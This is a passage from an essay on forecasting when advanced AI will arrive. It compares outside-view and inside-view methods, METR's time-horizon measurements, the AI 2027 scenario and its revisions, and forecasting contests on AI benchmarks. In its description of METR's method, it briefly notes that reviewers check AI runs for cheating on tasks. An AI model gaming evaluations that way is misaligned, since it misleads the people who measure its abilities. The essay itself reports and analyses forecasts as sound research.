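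Epoch AI found that outside-view models generally gave later dates than inside-view ones. Davidson's estimate doesn't reach 50% before 2100. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates how much computing it would take to match the brain or evolution and when someone could afford that much, reaches 50% in 2052. Outside-view models give later dates because they leave a substantial chance that AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs and takes centuries, but this doesn't show that their dates are more accurate.

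### Hanson and Yudkowsky on unprecedented events

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that none of these classes is suitable. When Hanson posted his question about inside and outside forecasts to the futurists' mailing list in 2005, Yudkowsky replied that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because an outside view needs many past cases of nearly the same thing. Kahneman's curriculum group could obviously be compared with other curriculum groups. When no class is obvious, Yudkowsky argued, people will choose one that gives the answer they already have in mind. He thought that any attempt to put a number on the date was bound to fail, including one based on the inside view.

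Hanson had suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that this class was biased, because Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find. He asked why Hanson didn't use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

Hanson answered the same day that people nearly always think their own problem is unique, so that belief shouldn't so easily excuse them from taking the outside view. He thought the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, and he noted that simple linear formulas had outperformed human judgment. But those formulas were based on hundreds of similar cases, and Hanson has only three or four growth transitions to work from.

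Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, argued this point with the example of a student who plans to finish an assignment eight days early. Her last three plans were just as optimistic, and each time she finished one or two days early. We should expect her to finish one or two days early again, whatever reasons she gives for why this time will be different, because her assignments are so similar. He thinks growth transitions differ too much from one another and from AI for this reasoning to apply.

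Yudkowsky showed how easily people can play what he calls "reference class tennis". One writer classed the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself with beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true by that writer's count. Hanson compared it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which would make any forecast of gradual change look far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that they chose the right class.

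Yudkowsky's alternative is the "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions from them. In a discussion of *The Weak Inside View*, he said that he was using it to predict "a qualitative speedup" and that Hanson was just extending a graph. Yudkowsky's approach avoids false precision, but it also makes the forecast hard to score, because a prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself rapidly has no date by which it can turn out wrong.

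In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson denied that he wanted to end the discussion with one graph and said he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He sees a continuum from outside views, which rely on surface features that have proved useful before, to inside views, which rely on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He therefore wanted to know how well earlier forecasters had done when they reasoned from concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a fair question, and Yudkowsky could reasonably ask the same about Hanson's concept of "growth mode".

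Yudkowsky is right that the experiments on planning don't show which reference class to use for AI, or whether to use one at all. But the lack of a good reference class doesn't make a causal argument more reliable, so forecasters using either approach should give wide ranges.

### Whether to keep the phrase "outside view"

Part of the confusion comes from the term "outside view" itself. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using it and listed the things he had heard them call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He put Cotra's model on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list, although Epoch AI classes it as an inside view.

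Kokotajlo likes reference classes and thinks most of the other methods have their uses, but he objects when people credit those methods with the results of experiments that never tested them. Suppose someone thinks their friends are biased towards early dates for AGI, and so doubles their own estimate of the time remaining. They may call this taking the outside view, but they didn't use past cases to decide to double the estimate rather than add 10%. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using, so that others can ask which class they chose and why.

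Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, replied that in his experience people usually make clear what they mean. He would reserve "outside view" for statistical reasoning that doesn't depend much on a causal model, and would have people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there are always several. He also worried that people may make the opposite mistake and trust causal arguments too much, because these are more satisfying than base rates and let people show off what they know.

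Garfinkel's example was a claim, common a few years earlier, that AI systems had recently reached the intelligence of insects. Since computers had also reached roughly the computing power of an insect brain, some people inferred that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the computing power of the human brain. Garfinkel pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had called machines insect-like around 1990, and that in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had said AI reached that level in the 1970s. If intelligent people keep getting this impression decades apart, the impression is weak evidence that anything has just changed. Another participant objected that Bostrom's remark may have been little more than a joke. Garfinkel accepted that this was possible, and that careful measurement would make the earlier cases less relevant.

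Kokotajlo and Garfinkel ended up agreeing on most of the substance. Both thought that a serious discussion should be about the particular method, though Garfinkel still found the phrase "the outside view" handy for broad statements. For AI forecasts, Kokotajlo's advice to avoid the phrase seems better, because it could refer to a forecast of 2% growth or of an economy that doubles every few weeks.

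### Earlier general-purpose technologies

AI progress can also be compared with inventions that took a long time to change most of the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They count both as transformative, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, and expect its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it. Factories, for example, could buy electric motors long before they rearranged production to get the most from them.

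Comparisons with technologies like electricity are easy to misuse. The slow spread of electricity is evidence about how long businesses take to change, but it has no obvious bearing on whether an AI system will pass a certain test next year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this distinction explicit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to set how fast society is transformed.

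Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. A forecaster predicting the number of promising molecules should look at progress in AI, but one predicting the number of approved drugs should also look at how long trials have taken. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat that delay as fixed, and want to know whether regulators could make testing faster.

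According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI company leaders reject the comparison because they expect superintelligent AI to remove such obstacles. The disagreement is about whether the causes of past delays would also slow AI. Factory owners had to redesign their factories because motors couldn't do it for them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might do much of the work of reorganising a business. Such a system would find it harder to shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

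Kapoor and colleagues base their view of AI capabilities on tests of current systems, not on the comparison with electricity. They think AI has progressed much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Better agents could overturn that result without weakening the electricity comparison.

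The same distinction applies to the other classes. Davidson's formula estimates when a capability will exist, while Hanson's growth periods concern what happens to the economy. He argues that machines able to do most mental work as well as people would be enough to speed up economic growth enormously, however slowly they arrived. So someone can, without contradiction, expect AGI soon and ordinary growth for years afterwards, or AGI late and a sudden acceleration when it comes.

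### How to choose a reference class

The simplest protection against reference class tennis is to write down which cases belong in the class, and what counts as success, before looking up the outcomes. This is hard for AGI, since anyone who has followed the debate knows roughly what probabilities "failed prophecies" and "growth transitions" will yield. Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes adjusted his inputs depending on whether the resulting probability seemed reasonable. For a forecaster who already knows roughly what each class will yield, the next best option is to report the results from every class considered, as Davidson did.

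The past cases should also resemble the new one in whatever causes the outcome. For a research goal, the causes are probably the difficulty of the problem and the number of people working on it. For the spread of a technology, they include cost, regulation and how much people have to change the way they work. Commenting on Kokotajlo's proposal, Yudkowsky suggested as a rule of thumb that if the new case differs from the examples more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and not using a reference class. A very mixed class can pass this test too easily. AI may differ no more from farming or industry than they differ from each other, but a class that varied can support only a very wide forecast.

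Finally, a forecaster can check whether the class would have worked in the past, using only what people knew at the time. Forecasts of steady growth would have done well from 1950 to 2003 and badly during the industrial revolution. The simple accelerating curve failed in 2004. Nobody can check Davidson's formula against earlier arrivals of AGI, but someone could check the value of *c* by listing the goals that scientific fields had set themselves by, say, 1900, including those they never reached, and counting how many they achieved in each decade. Davidson concentrated on building the method and says much more could be done to collect such data.

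Narrower questions about AI are much easier to answer by comparison with past events. To estimate how long a new benchmark will take to go from a score of 50% to 90%, forecasters can look at how long it took on many earlier benchmarks. The dates are known, and similar companies produced the scores using similar methods. Forecasters can also test a rule on one year's benchmarks and then on the next year's.

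## Trend lines and causal models: METR's time horizon and AI 2027

Scores on a single benchmark give only a short trend, because they can't go above 100% and often reach it within a few years. Scores on different benchmarks are also hard to compare, since 90% on one may be harder to reach than 90% on another. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a scale meant to last longer. It rates each task by how long it takes people, and each AI system by the length of the tasks it can do. Many AI forecasts now start from METR's chart of how that length has grown.

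A month later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the critic of the phrase "outside view", and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027. They used METR's chart too, but they also modelled why progress might speed up. Enough time has passed to check parts of both forecasts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it:

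1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
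4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

In log-odds, the curve is a straight line:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR had found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. Those two points make *b* about 0.57. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours.

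The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, though people often mistake it for the time the system can work alone. The system usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon at 50% doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

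METR's human testers had little background on each task, like new hires. The tasks had clear instructions and answers a computer could check, and AI systems did worse on messier work.

### Extending the line

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date.

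Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but its estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days as of October 2026, with a range of 104 to 158.

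A forecaster who extends the trend still has to decide where it starts. The doubling time for METR's time horizon is six and a half months over the whole record, but a little over four months since 2023.

The choice of doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks. If the best system has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, reaching eight hours, a full working day, takes log₂(8 / 3.1) = 1.37 doublings. That is about 10 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and between 5 and 6 months if it doubles every four. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 5.75 doublings, or about 40 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one.

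Ajeya Cotra, who built the "biological anchors" model and now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The best measured model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real, and gave a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low.

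In November METR updated its chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going from five hours to a 40-hour week is three doublings, and it took about a year. The four-month trend would have predicted this almost exactly. Cotra's forecast was too low because she gave more weight to the longer record.

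### How solid the measurements are

The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its task set had few tasks that long. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November set includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on these tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

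In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it could distort the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for this.

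Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Some of the growth in time horizons as AI systems passed through that range may come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

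### The causal model in AI 2027

Kokotajlo's team wanted to predict when AI systems would take over the research that produces better AI systems. The first milestone in their scenario was a superhuman coder, which could do the programming in AI research as well as the best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. Next came a superhuman AI researcher, which could also replace the scientists, and then superintelligence. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year.

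Their timeline model estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive in two ways. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the length that the forecaster thought such a coder would need. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", began with an estimate of when AI systems would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters then listed what such a system would still lack, such as the ability to handle much larger projects or work without quick feedback, and estimated how long each gap would take to close. A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one for the Edinburgh tram, turned these estimates into a spread of dates.

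Both versions also included a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose 12 months of work remain at the ordinary pace, and AI assistance makes research 1.5 times as fast during the first half and 3 times as fast during the second. The first half then takes four months and the second takes two, so the milestone arrives in six months.

But speeding up researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,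 output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Each step in this chain is plausible, but the final figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. This is typical of causal models of AI progress, which can predict a change in speed before it appears in a trend, but only by using quantities that nobody has measured well.

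### titotal's critique

In June 2025, someone writing under the name titotal published a detailed critique of the timeline model. The main complaint was that the model had very little empirical support, especially where it allowed for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The team gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, separately from any speed-up due to AI doing research.

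In the version they used, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05. Like Roodman's curve for economic growth, this one reaches infinity on a definite date, here after 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, whether the horizon starts at one minute or one day. The present horizon, the part METR had measured, therefore hardly affects the result. titotal drew several other curves that also fitted the data but gave very different forecasts.

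titotal also objected that the team had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and then used their own judgment for the date at which AI would reach the top. The dates they chose didn't match what their time-horizon forecast implied about the same tasks. And a graph they had used in publicity didn't represent a typical run of the model.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of AI 2027, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted the criticism of the graph and the mismatch, dropped one argument for superexponential growth, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended the use of judgment. A curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores could level off at 0.5, for example, even though people had already written solutions that scored 1.0. Some factors that obviously matter, such as AI speeding up research, also had no good data yet, so the team could only estimate them or leave them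 out.

Lifland argued for superexponential growth on the grounds that each doubling of task length probably requires fewer new skills when tasks are already long. An AI system that can carry out a 100-year project probably has nearly all the skills it would need for a 1,000-year one, while going from one-day to ten-day tasks may require it to learn to plan and recover from mistakes. He admitted that the particular curve was fairly arbitrary. He said that without superexponential growth, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were significantly less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

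He also called the model the "least bad" one available. A commenter replied that being the best of a weak field didn't make it strong, and that hand-picked parameters mostly recorded the authors' intuitions. The commenter has a point, because a reader who saw the fitted curves could easily have thought that the data implied the dates. But writing the intuitions down as parameters let titotal find the ones that mattered most, which would have been much harder if the forecast had said only that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027.

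### How the authors' dates moved

The team expected a superhuman coder later than many readers of the scenario assumed. When the scenario came out, the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and Lifland's personal median was 2030. By the time of the exchange with titotal, an updated version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

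In December 2025 they replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI will reach a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to mid 2028 and Lifland had moved his to mid 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. METR's new task set and newly tested models showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

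In a plain extrapolation with ten doublings to go, the faster rate, which came from measurements, brings the date forward by 15 months. Lowering the requirement, a change based on one forecaster's impression of one model, removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months.

The threshold is a weak point in any forecast based on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. So in August they gave most weight to "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

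Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives spring 2028, close to his April date. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar answer, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters working separately.

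### The revision of November 2026

The next revision was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, most of which Anthropic redacted before publication. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

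All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on one before 2029. Simple extrapolations of several measures gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The team also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves less weight because it relies on unlikely runs of a model that had just underestimated what it was built to predict.

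Other well-informed outsiders had also expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that people inside the companies had been saying in public that progress was about to accelerate. Kokotajlo's team had noted such statements in April but gave them little weight. If METR's estimate is right, the team should have given them more. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because they haven't seen the evidence that METR found most informative.

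### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI 2027 made many concrete predictions, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, scored those for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which something the scenario expected in 13 months would take 20. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With more data in July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

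Some of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 were clearly too early. A commenter discussing GPT-5 pointed out that the scenario had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. Another noted that the scenario's superexponential curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. Metavert gives only three to four hours for leading models that METR tested in 2026.

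The record for 2026 is more mixed. The scenario's chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened, as AI companies' coding products grew very quickly. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which hasn't happened. The scenario also puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, and its authors estimate that the real gap is at least four months. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

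By November the authors judged that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. So AI 2027 predicted progress that was too fast on most measures, but it may have underestimated the feedback loop that drives the rest of the scenario.

The authors graded their own predictions for 2025, and the result depends on how they averaged. Averaging over categories gives 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. Still, they published the predictions in advance and reported several failures, which is more than most forecasters of AI have done.

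The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks this sort of grading misses the larger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their own employees give to AI. Faisal reports that the resulting 80% horizons were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, and those from AI 2027 were more than 100 times longer.

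These figures don't measure quite the same thing. Employees' requests depend on background knowledge, many have no answer that a computer can check, and some may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. A constant gap wouldn't affect the doubling time. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. He had only four months of data and nothing comparable from Anthropic, where METR had found the acceleration.

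METR's new tests also suggest that progress on checkable tasks carries over only partly to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

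### What each method assumes

Trend extrapolation works as long as the causes of past growth continue at the same rate, even if nobody knows what they are. It fails when one of them runs out or a new one appears. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January revision, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of companies' computing. Companies can increase a small part of their computing budget tenfold in a year, but they can't do that with most of it. The argument was sensible, but METR's November figures show no slowdown so far.

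A causal model can allow for such changes, but it fails if the forecaster leaves out an important cause or misjudges its strength. Errors also grow in a model with a feedback loop. If the modeled research is slightly too fast in the first year, it produces better AI, which makes research faster still in the second. AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model have now erred in both directions, so inside-view forecasts of AI aren't always too early. The largest recent surprise was that AI sped up research sooner than the AI Futures Model predicted.

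Whether a trend line is an outside view depends on what counts as a case. If every past doubling of the time horizon is a case, there have been about a dozen since 2019, and the average time per doubling is a kind of base rate. The forecaster doesn't need to know how AI systems work, and can't use a hopeful plan to explain away the record. In these respects, extending the line is like Seymour Fox recalling other curriculum teams.

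But Fox's teams were separate projects, while the doublings are successive stages of one process. The doublings share the same causes, such as growing investment in computing, so if those causes weaken, all the later doublings slow down together. A dozen doublings are therefore much weaker evidence than a dozen independent cases. The trend also covers only the horizon itself, so predicting a date for an automated coder requires an inside-view judgment about what horizon is enough.

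A forecaster could take a fuller outside view by collecting exponential trends from many technologies and counting how often they continued at the same rate for another five or ten doublings. That would give a base rate for the assumption, behind extrapolations of METR's chart, that the trend will continue.

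## Superforecasters and specialists on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Before METR published its first time horizons in 2025, the AI forecasts that were easiest to check were about scores on particular benchmarks. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. For each benchmark, they gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

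| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had thought 90% likely. When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that he would have guessed slower progress. Google's Minerva model nearly reached 52% three years early.

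Google announced Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If it had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing was bad luck for the forecasters, but it affects only the first year's score. They had expected scores to climb gradually over four years, but most of the increase came at once.

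The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026, four years later.

Nobody can check whether specialists would have done better, because *Language models surprised us*, a later review of these forecasts, found no similar predictions that other machine-learning researchers had made in advance. Steinhardt thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

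### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour on them, using both the inside and the outside view (Steinhardt 2022, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*).

For the inside view of MATH, they listed ways to improve on Minerva. The model chose its answer to each problem by majority vote over many attempts, and a better way of choosing, for example, might add 8 points. More training on mathematical text might add 5. Altogether, Steinhardt expected the score to rise 21 points, to 71%, if a large company tried.

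The outside-view forecast started from the past rate of progress on MATH, about 2.9 points a month. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of that rate. This also gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, based partly on how often companies had published leading language models. He then raised his median to 73% because he had underestimated progress before and the Metaculus community was at 74%.

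| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change since June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Past rate of progress continues | 85.1% | 82% to 89% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Actual result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt and Metaculus did well on both benchmarks. The Hypermind forecasters improved on MATH, but for the second year running the MMLU result was far outside their range. Steinhardt had said in advance that their MMLU forecast looked too low. One existing model was best at the scientific subjects and another at the rest, and he calculated that a model with both strengths would already score 74.2%, which was above Hypermind's median. Anyone who knew where to find the published results could have done this calculation.

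Two good forecasts are a short track record, and these two were not really independent, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record. When Steinhardt later checked his reasoning, he found that he had listed most of the right sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

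In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger contest held from June to October 2022, generalists and specialists answered the same questions. In a write-up of the tournament, Williams divides the 169 participants into 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and answered many shorter-range questions. They worked alone at first and then in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

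By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. For the three results that are benchmark scores, these must be the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one.

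| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the four results are connected. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', a ratio of about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they were so closely linked that a gold medal guaranteed the other three, the chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The right ratio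 is somewhere in between, probably closer to the lower one.

The experts may also have heard about Minerva sooner. Most participants made their first forecasts around July, just after Google announced it. The superforecasters then gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50%. They raised this forecast a lot by October. By then, one participant had read about Steinhardt's contest and took its first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Even after the two groups had been able to read each other's arguments for four months, the superforecasters gave the eventual result a 9.3% chance.

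### Scoring the Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six difficult problems. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that their systems had solved five of that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for a gold medal.

On this question the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.955 and the experts' was 0.835. Both scores were very poor, and the difference between them was small.

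The Brier score is not very good at comparing forecasts of unlikely events, because it can't go above 1. Someone who had put the chance of gold at 0.1% would have scored 0.998, only slightly worse than the superforecasters. The logarithmic score, −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has no upper limit. Halving the probability of something that then happens makes the score worse by one bit.

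| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 5.44 |
| Paul Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 3.64 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 3.54 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 2.64 |
| Even odds | 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 |

The experts beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the logarithmic score, because they had given an AI gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. If no AI system had won gold, the superforecasters would have been ahead by only 0.1 bits. One event isn't enough to determine whether the right forecast in 2022 was 10% or 50%. The experts' forecast was better by the Brier score if the true chance was above about 5%.

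The other two forecasts in the table came from a public disagreement. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI progress to be smoother than Yudkowsky does, and in November 2021 they looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records that he put the chance of an AI winning gold in one of the next four Olympiads below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, although he had spent less time on it than Christiano, who had looked up past problems and medal thresholds.

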